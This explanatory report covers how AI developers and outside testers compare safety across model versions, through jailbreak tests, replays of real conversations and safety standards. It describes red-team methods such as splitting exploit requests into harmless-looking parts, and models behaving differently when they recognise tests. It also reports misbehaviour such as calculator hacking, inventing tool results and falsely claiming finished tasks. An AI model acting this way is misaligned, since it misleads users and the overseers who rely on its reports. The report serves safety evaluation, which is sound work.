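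Rerunning the older models on the new test solves much of this problem. Anthropic did this for its automated attacks on the models' cybersecurity safeguards, after removing two tasks, adding seven and upgrading one grader. The four models' scores can be compared with each other, but not with those in earlier cards. Anthropic replaced its long-conversation test for influence campaigns on social media with a broader one that counts partial help as harmful. A model could score lower on the new test than its predecessor did on the old one without being less safe.

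The rules can also change between versions, so an answer that counted as a violation in one may be acceptable in the next. For example, Fable 5's safeguards blocked searches of source code for security flaws, but Fable 5.1 is allowed to do them for any user.

An outside test of Fable 5.1 shows how much a failure count can depend on the definition of failure. The company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get the model to help exploit known security flaws, and reported 11 possible failures. Anthropic decided that one was permitted defensive work. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that looked defensive or educational, which Anthropic's policy also allows. Four of the ten led to a working exploit, but only with help from a less capable model. Anthropic counts no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and expects that weaker models could produce comparable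 results unaided. Someone who counts successful policy evasions could reasonably count four. Comparing two versions on this kind of failure requires using the same definition for both.

Even an identical test can work differently if the new version is better at recognising it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next versions on 9 November, ten weeks after Fable 5.1. Three days later, cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) criticised the new system card for giving little or no estimate of how the model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, or in which direction. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, a judge studying the model's internal activity linked this awareness to a specific choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

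Differences in how often models recognise tests could substantially distort a comparison between versions. Suppose that two versions both misbehave in 2% of situations they take to be real and 0.5% of those they recognise as tests. If the older version recognises 32% of the tests and the newer one 43%, measured misbehaviour will fall from 1.52% to about 1.36%. The newer version will seem about 11% safer, although it behaves no better in real use. If recognising a test made the models misbehave more, the newer version would look worse.

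Small regressions can also add up when models are updated often. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and an addendum on GPT-6.1 Terra. If each of ten updates raised a failure rate by 5%, a comparison of any two consecutive versions would probably miss the increase, but the final rate would be 63% higher than the first. Comparing a new version with several older ones helps. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.1 Instant. It did better than the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant on all of OpenAI's difficult conversations, but slightly worse than the October version on four types.

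### Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5

Outside testers can avoid some of these problems by running the same test on both versions. Timm and colleagues tried their fixed attacks on Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5. Among the 500 expert attacks, the number of universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten to zero. In the other four domains, the number stayed about the same or rose. Grok 4.5 also had more universal jailbreaks overall when the researchers combined attacks at random.

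The improvement in biology is unlikely to be due to chance. If each of the ten jailbreaks had been equally likely to turn up on either version, the probability of all ten being on the older one would be about one in 1,000. The evidence is somewhat weaker if several were near-copies of one another. The 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak may also exaggerate the fall, since the count would still go from ten to zero if each attack had dropped only from 80% to 70%.

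A fix aimed only at biology would produce this pattern. A single score for all five domains would have hidden the improvement, while a test of biology alone would have made the new model look much safer. The researchers found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and none on the newer Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparison can't show whether either company's newer model is stronger or weaker.

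A new version sometimes keeps a weakness that is already public. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that a published jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Releasing a version with a known regression

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant despite finding regressions, and Anthropic did the same with Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Their most common reason for going ahead was that something outside the model compensates for the weakness. OpenAI pointed to ChatGPT's safeguards against sexual content. Anthropic updated the claude.ai system prompt before launching Fable 5.1, after reviewers found that the model sometimes implied that self-harm could be a useful way of coping. The model handled 60% of long conversations about suicide and self-harm appropriately without a system prompt, and 94% on claude.ai.

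This is a good defence for people who use Anthropic's own app, where the claude.ai prompt has a large measured effect. It is weaker for people who use other companies' products built on the same model. Anthropic's classifiers may still apply to those products, but the claude.ai prompt does not, and Anthropic can only encourage those companies to write comparable instructions. A counselling app built on Fable 5.1 without such instructions could behave much more like the model that scored 60%.

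A new version may also be safer or more useful in other ways. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 refused 93.75% of malicious requests to operate a computer, compared with 81.70% for Opus 4.8. In tests without a system prompt, it also wrongly refused fewer legitimate requests on sensitive subjects, 0.09% compared with 0.35%. If such legitimate requests outnumbered harmful ones by 100 to one, then for every 10,000 harmful requests, Opus 5 would give 112 more harmful answers than Opus 4.8 but wrongly refuse 2,600 fewer legitimate requests. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious the 112 answers are, since extra detail about drug use might be acceptable but help with a weapon would not.

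The companies also argue that offline tests exaggerate the problem because they consist of unusually hard cases. The tests do overstate failure rates, but this does not account for a regression, because both versions faced the same cases. Dismissing a regression would require online evidence strong enough to show that real users were no worse off, and for the rarest harms the evidence is usually too weak.

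Another criticism is that readers often can't tell what result would have stopped a release. OpenAI does not state how large a regression in self-harm answers it would have accepted from GPT-5.3 Instant. Without a limit set in advance, a company can find a plausible explanation for a bad result and release the model anyway, as OpenAI did when it set aside its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about how Anthropic judges dangerous capabilities. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but notes that the scores keep rising and asks what score would have reached that threshold.

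Criticising these disclosures too harshly also risks discouraging them. Readers know about the regressions in GPT-5.3 Instant and Fable 5.1 because OpenAI and Anthropic looked for them and published what they found. A company that tested fewer categories, or published only an average, would have reported fewer regressions.

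## Replaying real conversations through a new version before release

Tests built from hard prompts show how a model handles difficult cases, but not how often it will fail in everyday use. OpenAI tries to forecast that rate with deployment simulation, in which the new model writes the next answer in real conversations people had with the current model. Williams and colleagues tested the method on GPT-5 Thinking and its successors. It usually predicted which kinds of forbidden content would become much more or less common, but a few forecasts were badly wrong, and the method can't measure the rarest failures.

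### How the replay works

The procedure has five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers fix the judge's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of new answers that the judge flags is the forecast.
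5. After release, the same judge reads the new model's real answers, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Suppose someone asked the old model about a rash, then about a cream, and then whether to double the dose. The new model receives the whole exchange, including the old model's first two answers, and writes only the third. The simulation doesn't show how the user would have reacted. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

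The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were unsafe or forbidden answers, such as hate or help with self-harm. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered final forecasts on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but no one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

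The same judge produces both the predicted rate and the rate measured after release, so a good forecast doesn't show that the judge is right. If the judge wrongly flags ten answers in 100,000, it will do so both in the simulation and after release, and the two rates will still match.

### Getting the direction right

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's set of hard prompts, which covers nine kinds of forbidden content. Over three releases, 13 of the rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of those changes, and the hard prompts predicted seven.

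Only four of the 13 cases come from the blinded GPT-5.4 forecasts. The simulation got all four right and the hard prompts got two. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no version had failed on any prompt, so the test couldn't predict the direction of the change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the hard prompts nine times, about what guessing would achieve.

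The simulation missed only one of the large changes, a regression in forbidden sexual content from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. It forecast that the rate would fall by about a third, but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 answers.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times, so if the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the actual rate might be 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. An error of 1.5 times can hide a regression as large as the 44% rise in harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

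### No better overall than assuming no change

A developer could also forecast a new model's failure rates by assuming that they will equal the old model's. The simulation did not beat this assumption overall (p = 0.66). It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but some of its errors were very large. The table shows three of its successes followed by three of its failures, as rates per 100,000 answers:

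| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The last row shows the worst error. Calculator hacking, in which the model passes off a calculation as a web search, was 21 times more common than forecast. Chance can't explain the gap, because in 200,000 conversations the actual rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would produce about 70 cases, and the forecast rate about three. A developer relying on the simulation would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it tripled.

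The overall score gives most weight to common behaviours, so a few of them decided the result. The simulation would have won if fabricated facts had been left out, but would have lost by much more without its success on tool results. A copying error also put the registered GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and correcting it raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

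Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed, which makes the assumption of no change hard to beat. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption for eight. But this comparison favours the simulation, because assuming no change is off by a factor of at least 1.5 for all 11, and nobody knows before release which behaviours will change that much.

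The simulation also beat rate forecasts derived from the hard prompts (p = 0.047). The researchers had corrected an error in those forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmatory.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success. A retrospective run on a simulation of GPT-5.1 showed that it would have found calculator hacking before release. This result is encouraging, but calculator hacking was relatively common in GPT-5.1, so it provides little evidence about whether the audit would detect rare misbehaviour.

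### Unrealistic simulation and changed traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people's conversations change after the new model comes out. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

forecast ÷ real rate = (rate on old conversations ÷ rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations ÷ real rate)

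The first two rates come from simulations of GPT-5.4. The first ratio measures the effect of changed traffic, and the second measures how realistic the simulation is. If a simulation finds half the real failures but the old conversations are twice as risky as the new ones, the two errors cancel and the forecast looks perfect.

Most of the largest errors came from unrealistic simulation. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated answers with different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. However, they can measure a simulation's realism only for a model already in use, and a new model may depend on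 tools or settings that the simulation reproduces less well.

### Rates that drift while the model stays the same

Failure rates can also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly rates varied within each deployment with how much rates changed between successive versions. At the median, the variation within a deployment was larger than the change between versions, but the largest changes were between versions.

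If a developer compares the old version's last month with the new version's first, a change in what users ask about can look like a change in the model. Suppose a model fabricates facts in ten of every 10,000 answers about schoolwork and in two of every 10,000 other answers. If schoolwork makes up 10% of traffic in August and 30% in October, the overall rate rises from 2.8 to 4.4 per 10,000. A version released in September would seem 57% worse, even if it behaved exactly like the old one. A fall in schoolwork's share of traffic could likewise hide a real regression.

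A developer can avoid this with an A/B test or by replaying the same conversations through both versions. Replaying them needs no real users, which is one of the best arguments for simulation.

Some of the apparent drift may come from the product rather than from users, because OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings during the deployments. Some is probably chance. If 200,000 conversations cover seven weeks, a failure with a rate of 10 per 100,000 will appear about three times a week, and a random rise from two cases to five would look like a 2.5-fold increase in the rate. Even so, the researchers now think that replaying only the most recent conversations may give better forecasts than replaying the longer periods they used.

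### Comparing one simulation with another

In the system card for GPT-5.6, published in July 2026, OpenAI changed how it used the method by replaying GPT-5.5 conversations through both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and comparing the two simulated failure rates. Even if the simulation misses half of each model's failures, the comparison still shows whether one model fails more often.

The simulation forecast that forbidden sexual content would rise 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and that unsafe answers about mental health would fall by roughly 40%. OpenAI judged that the absolute rate of sexual content was still low and released the model. At ChatGPT's 2025 volume, an extra 0.02% of answers would be about 525,000 a day, before safeguards block any.

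OpenAI used a 10% significance threshold without correcting for the number of categories, which could produce about one false alarm for every ten unchanged categories. The comparison also assumes that the simulation is equally realistic for both models, but OpenAI could check this only for GPT-5.5. For that model, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

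The final step, checking the forecasts after release, has been harder to keep up. OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had since changed the simulation too much. The safety and alignment sections of the GPT-6 Astra card, published in September, do not report how the GPT-5.6 forecasts turned out.

Those sections do report a simulation of coding agents working inside OpenAI. Replaying an agent's work is difficult because it may run hundreds of commands, and letting an unreleased model run them on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Another model therefore imitates the systems' replies, using the original record and a copy of the code from that time. In the earlier study, these aids raised the rate at which a judge mistook the simulated work for real from 11.6% to 49.5%, where 50% would be a perfect imitation.

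On 54,218 internal tasks, OpenAI found 34 serious violations by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models were equally prone to violations, a gap that large would appear by chance less than once in 1,000 comparisons. The imitation was less convincing this time, at 42.6%, and Astra's working notes showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic. The gap in violations was about as large when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such awareness.

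### Failures too rare to replay

If a failure occurs in about one in 200,000 messages, the simulation's limit, a replay of 200,000 conversations will contain one failure on average and none 37% of the time. To show that a new version had doubled the rate, a developer would need about 4.7 million replays per version, compared with 1.3 million conversations in the whole study. At ChatGPT's 2025 volume, that one-in-200,000 rate would mean about 13,000 failures a day.

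The limit for unknown kinds of misbehaviour is higher. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. To be almost certain of appearing that often, a behaviour needs a rate of about one in 35,000, or 20 expected cases. The audit found nothing new, but a new kind of failure slightly rarer than this could still exist. The researchers also did not test their assumption about what the audit would detect.

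Larger replays would lower both limits but would not reveal attacks absent from past traffic. Even past attacks are only a partial guide, because the attacker was responding to the old model. Someone who gave up after GPT-5.2 refused might have carried on if GPT-5.4 had begun to help.

The replays also tend to miss policy evasion spread over several conversations, because the judge decides only whether the last answer is a violation.

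The ChatGPT replays exclude temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, OpenAI API requests and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. Someone planning serious misuse has good reason to choose one of these options, so the forecasts are better evidence about accidents in ordinary conversations than about deliberate misuse.

### Replaying more of the risky conversations

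Williams and colleagues suggest using stratified sampling to find rarer failures. The developer groups conversations by risk, replays more of the riskier ones, and then weights each group's failure rate by that group's share of real traffic. The weighting corrects for the uneven sample, as in importance sampling.

Suppose a classifier marks 1% of conversations as risky. The new model fails in one of every 2,500 of these and in one in a million of the rest, so the overall rate is about one in 200,000. The developer can afford 200,000 replays:

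| Group | Share of traffic | Expected failures if all replays are random | Expected failures with 100,000 replays per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1% | 0.8 | 40 |
| Other | 99% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Random sampling finds about one failure, too few for a reliable estimate of the failure rate. The divided sample finds about 40. Multiplying the group's failure rate by its 1% share of messages gives four failures per million messages, close to the true total of five.

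The method is especially useful for comparing versions, because detecting a doubling of the failure rate within the risky group would take about 59,000 replays per version instead of 4.7 million. LASER, described on OpenAI's alignment research blog, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out valuable data for safety evaluation, and a similar approach might be able to select the risky group.

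But the other 99% of traffic remains almost unmeasured. If 100,000 replays from that group produce no failures, the failure rate there could still be as high as 30 per million by the rule of three, six times the true rate for all traffic. A classifier trained on past failures would also tend to miss new kinds of failure and leave them in this larger group. Calculator hacking, for example, can arise from an ordinary sum that no classifier would mark as dangerous. Stratified sampling therefore works best for failures whose warning signs are already known.

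### What outside auditors can do

Outside auditors have no access to companies' private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested whether auditors could instead use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Volunteers received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

The researchers replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would behave better, and were right 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. That is surprisingly good for such old data, but too unreliable to settle whether a particular behaviour has become worse.

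Sheahan and Carroll (2026), two of the same researchers, extended the test to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The replays also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 about as often as real use did. However, errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours related to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task. About two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, so they hardly resemble long agent tasks.

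Replaying WildChat conversations is no better at finding rare failures. With 100,000 replays, a failure must occur at a rate of about three in 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. For the 11 models that appeared in both tests, the ranking almost exactly matched a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits with invented scenarios. This could mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about how a model behaves in dangerous situations. Sheahan and Carroll note that it could also mean that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty.

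An outside auditor who forecasts a failure rate for another company's model also can't tell whether the forecast is off by a factor of two or 20 unless that company publishes its own figures. OpenAI could calculate the average error of forecasts made from WildChat only because it had the real rates. WildChat may also work better for OpenAI's models than for others, since it consists of conversations with earlier OpenAI models.

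Auditors also usually can't read a model's full working notes, which help a judge tell a lie from a mistake. In the main study, hiding the notes from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but this difference could be due to chance. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger comparison, the error roughly tripled for one behaviour, presenting uncertain information as certain.

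No independent replication or detailed critique of deployment simulation seems to have appeared since June 2026. Williams and colleagues encourage other companies to test how well public conversations predict their own models' failure rates. Those tests would also show whether WildChat is useful for models other than OpenAI's.

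## Setting safety standards for failures that are rarely seen

Someone has to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release, even though neither tests nor replays can measure how often the rarest failures happen. Engineers who build aircraft and driverless cars faced this problem earlier. They test as much as they can, but they also keep critical systems simple, count milder accidents as well as deaths, and write out the argument for safety so that others can check it. People who set standards for language models can borrow some of these methods, although attackers, unlike accidents, adapt to tests. No published rule for language models appears to set a maximum failure rate.

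### Ten billion hours between failures

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long engineers would have to test software that controls aircraft. If the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight can be at most one in a billion, the average time between failures must be about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running continuously, engineers would wait about 114 years, on average, to see one failure.

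Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which researchers repeatedly tested a program and fixed the bug behind each failure. The program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If each further fix cut the failure rate about fourfold, as the trend suggested, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes. But finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug causes fewer failures than the one before. A company that patches every jailbreak it finds faces similar diminishing returns.

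Language models are easier to test than aircraft software in one respect, because a company can run thousands of copies at once. However, Butler and Finelli point out that testers also have to check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. The judge that does this for a chatbot makes mistakes.

Littlewood and Strigini also concluded in 1993 that testing can't confirm extreme reliability in software, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* recounts. A simple calculation shows how little a clean test supports on its own. Suppose a tester has no idea of the failure rate and treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean tests, the chance that the next s will also be clean is

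(n + 1) ÷ (n + s + 1)

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the chance of seeing no failure is about 50% over the next 1,000 and 0.1% over the next million. A tester with good reasons to expect a low failure rate could be more confident, but the extra confidence would come from those reasons, not from the test.

Aircraft engineers look for such reasons in the design. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that engineers should build critical systems so that mathematical proofs of correctness are feasible, with few interacting parts whose failures are simple to model. Some standards also limit the use of statistics. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes one that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Another, IEC 61508, recommends statistical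 testing for the most demanding systems but recognises that such testing can rarely demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

A proof requires an exact statement of what the system must do. An engineer can write such a statement for a valve that must close above a certain pressure, but nobody has written one for "never give useful help with a weapon". Engineers can still prove, for example, that the ordinary software around a model passes every answer through a classifier before it reaches the user, but they can't prove in the same way that the classifier will recognise a harmful answer.

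### 275 million miles

Driverless cars are closer to language models, because they too have to handle situations that nobody can list in advance. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. By the calculation behind the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

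Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show, before release, that self-driving cars were safe enough. They called for new ways of demonstrating safety and for regulations designed from the start to change with the technology.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, just under the distance in that calculation. At the 2013 national rate, about three people would die over those miles. Even with no deaths, the record would fall just short of showing that the cars are no more deadly than human drivers.

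The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Even allowing for chance in the small count, the reduction is at least about 85%. Researchers can reach firm conclusions sooner by choosing outcomes that are common enough to compare. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* compared injuries of any kind, airbag deployments and serious injuries at 56.7 million miles.

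Milder crashes are an imperfect guide to severe ones, because driverless cars improve on human drivers more in some types of crash than in others. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers have, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. If most deaths came from a type of crash that had improved little, the drop in the overall injury rate would overstate the drop in deaths. Similarly, a developer who counts mildly harmful answers because dangerous ones are too rare to compare could overestimate how much the dangerous ones have declined.

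The record also covers only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, which analysts see as a limit of the data (Quartz, 2026). The miles built up over years of software changes, so they don't measure the latest version by itself. Waymo decides on new releases using a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, rather than its mileage, and treats the crash record as a later check.

### Accidents don't look for weaknesses

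Road hazards such as rain and careless drivers don't target a car's weaknesses, so if conditions stay much the same, the crash rate over the last 100 million miles is a reasonable guide to the next 100 million. A crash in one city also doesn't make the same crash more likely in another, whereas a published jailbreak can work everywhere within hours. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a possible new cause of crashes, and no number of test miles without an attack would show how often those crashes will happen.

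Attackers can also choose their target. A safer car prevents some crashes whatever other companies sell, but someone whose request one chatbot refuses can try another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that protection against misuse therefore depends heavily on the weakest capable models. Making the best-protected model ten times harder to break does little to stop an attacker who can use a weaker one for the same purpose. So how well a standard prevents deliberate misuse depends on which companies it covers as well as how strict it is.

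### A maximum failure rate

The most direct standard would cap how often a model may fail, for example at one harmful answer per 100,000 harmful requests, with 95% confidence. A model would pass if it gave 300,000 independent answers without a failure. The trouble is that many acceptable models would fail such a test:

| True failure rate | Chance of 300,000 answers without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% |
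| 1 in 200,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 97% |

A model with half the permitted failure rate would fail the test more than three times out of four. A test of two million answers that allowed up to 12 failures would be fairer. That model would pass it about 79% of the time, while a model exactly at the limit would pass less than 5% of the time.

A developer could make the limit easier to meet without making the model safer. If the limit applied to all messages, and one message in 10,000 were a harmful request, a model that failed on 10% of harmful requests would fail on only one message in 100,000. The developer could also use easier prompts, choose a more lenient judge, or retake the test. A model exactly at the limit has a 51% chance of passing at least one of 14 independent attempts.

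The number of miles required also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, 64 million miles without a death would be enough, instead of 275 million.

A cap on the failure rate also permits more harm as a product's use grows. ChatGPT's daily consumer messages rose almost sixfold in the year to June 2025, so a model that stayed at its permitted rate would have failed almost six times as often each day by the end of that year. A regulator could cap the expected number of failures instead, but then the most widely used products would need the largest tests.

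This kind of standard suits accidents better than attacks. A company can estimate how often its model gives dangerous advice about medicines by sampling ordinary conversations, but it can't sample jailbreaks that don't exist yet. Even for accidents, a single rate can hide a serious fault that affects few people, such as bad advice in one language, unless the standard sets separate limits for different groups.

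### A minimum attack cost

A standard could instead set a minimum amount of money or skilled work needed to find a universal jailbreak. A model might pass if experts with a stated level of access found none in 100 hours. This is closer to how security specialists think, and it accounts for attackers who retry.

The effort needed to find a failure depends on who is searching. A company could make its model look safer by hiring inexperienced testers, giving them little information, or fixing only the attacks they reported and inviting the same team back. It could also raise the cost of an attack by charging more for the model. A fair test would specify the testers' skills, access and tools, and measure effort in more than one way.

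An average cost can also make a model seem better protected than it is. Suppose an attacker searching at random would spend $14,200 on average to find a universal jailbreak, the minimum that FAR.AI calculated for its two best-protected models. Someone who spent $1,420 would have about a 10% chance of finding one. If 100 people each spent that much on independent searches, about ten would succeed, and the first could share the jailbreak with everyone else.

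Requiring attacks to take a minimum amount of effort doesn't protect against failures that happen without an attacker. A person in distress can receive a dangerous answer without searching for one. The standard could also miss policy evasion, since testers looking for one attack that works on most harmful requests have little reason to spend weeks collecting innocent-looking answers. The effort needed can also fall below what was measured in 2026 without any change to the model, as search tools improve and people publish new methods.

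### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

The *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*, which FAR.AI published with its leaderboard in July 2026, is an example of a standard based on required safeguards. Timm and colleagues start from the idea that a leading model should have the defences that competitors already use against attacks anyone can find. They recommend several layers of defence, including separate checks on requests, the model's reasoning and its answers. They also recommend training models to prioritise the developer's instructions over the user's, and testing combinations of attacks as well as single ones.

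The standard requires a model to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that stop any known or easily found version of the listed attacks from reliably producing usable help. It covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues conclude that several leading models don't yet meet it.

One objection to a list of required safeguards is that compliance depends on which defences a company has rather than on outcomes. A company could install classifiers for requests and answers, tune them so loosely that they block almost nothing, and still claim to comply. Another company with an unusual but effective defence might fail because it lacked a listed safeguard.

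This objection applies only partly to FAR.AI's standard, because the listed attacks must also fail, so a company with badly tuned classifiers wouldn't pass. The recommended defences are advice on how to meet the standard, and other defences that stopped the attacks would presumably also meet it. The objection is stronger against a pure checklist, but even a checklist has an advantage when failures are very rare, because an inspector can confirm that a classifier is running but not that the failure rate is one in a billion.

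A better objection is that the standard measures outcomes only for known kinds of attack. A company could train its model on FAR.AI's published descriptions and leave it vulnerable to other attacks. FAR.AI responds that the attacks can form more than 100 million combinations, that it held some back, and that it will add new ones in later versions. This makes it hard to pass by memorising individual prompts, but a company could still concentrate on the general methods FAR.AI describes. FAR.AI would probably welcome that, since those are the attacks most people can find.

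FAR.AI concludes that a model that fails the standard has a weakness other companies already know how to reduce. It calls the standard a floor because a model may pass and still have many weaknesses. The standard is therefore much more useful for identifying badly protected models than for deciding whether a well-protected one is safe enough.

### What the Minimal Standard leaves out

Some of the gaps follow from choices that made the test clearer. FAR.AI wanted half of its 360 test requests to have technical content that was harmful whatever the user's stated purpose. Two experts rated each of these, and the researchers revised any request that a user could make acceptable by leaving out their intention. This left the judge with fewer borderline cases, but a test built this way will mostly miss policy evasion.

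The researchers left out adaptive attacks and tested the models only as chatbots, not as agents that carry out long tasks. They ran most tests at high reasoning settings, which let the model reason for longer and generally make it harder to jailbreak. If the company offers a lower setting, an attacker can choose it, and a model that passed at a high setting could fail there. A standard meant to protect the public should therefore cover the weakest setting the company offers.

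The judge missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology but only 11.4% in cyber, so finding no universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence of good protection in biology than in cyber.

### When two safeguards fail together

Timm and colleagues compare layers of safeguards to the engines of an aeroplane that can land safely if one fails. Layers seem to make tiny failure rates possible. If the model wrongly helps with one harmful request in 1,000, and a classifier misses one harmful answer in 1,000, only one harmful request in a million should result in a harmful answer reaching the user.

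That calculation assumes the two layers fail independently. Butler and Finelli examined the same assumption in aviation, where engineers sometimes have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the output that most versions produce. Worn parts in two engines may fail independently, but separate teams can make the same mistake about a difficult case. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the failure rates aviation requires, because checking the assumption would take as much testing as measuring the whole system's failure rate.

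An attacker makes independence even less likely by looking for inputs that get past every layer. Suppose the model answers one harmful request in 1,000, and the classifier usually misses one harmful answer in 1,000 but misses half of those produced by a certain kind of attack. If nearly all the model's failures come from that attack, about one harmful request in 2,000 will succeed, 500 times the rate that independence would give. The classifier is still useful because it halves the number of failures. But a company can't multiply the two miss rates and present the result as evidence that the complete system is safe. It has to test both layers together, against attacks designed to beat both.

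### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. For a language model, a company might argue that its safeguards block most requests for help with biological weapons, that experts need weeks to find a way around them, and that its staff would notice an attack and stop it within a day. The evidence might include red-team results for the first two claims and records of practice attacks for the third. A reviewer would check the evidence and whether serious harm would be unlikely if all three claims were true.

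The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, reports that some developers have begun to explore documents modelled on safety cases and ways to estimate the risk that remains after all safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduces safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

A safety case can combine evidence that the other kinds of standard treat separately, such as a measured accident rate, the resources an attack requires, the number of users and the speed of the company's response. It can also include a comparison with the previous version, with the largest acceptable increase in failures set before the test. But a model passes only when a reviewer finds the argument convincing, so how strict the standard is depends on the reviewer.

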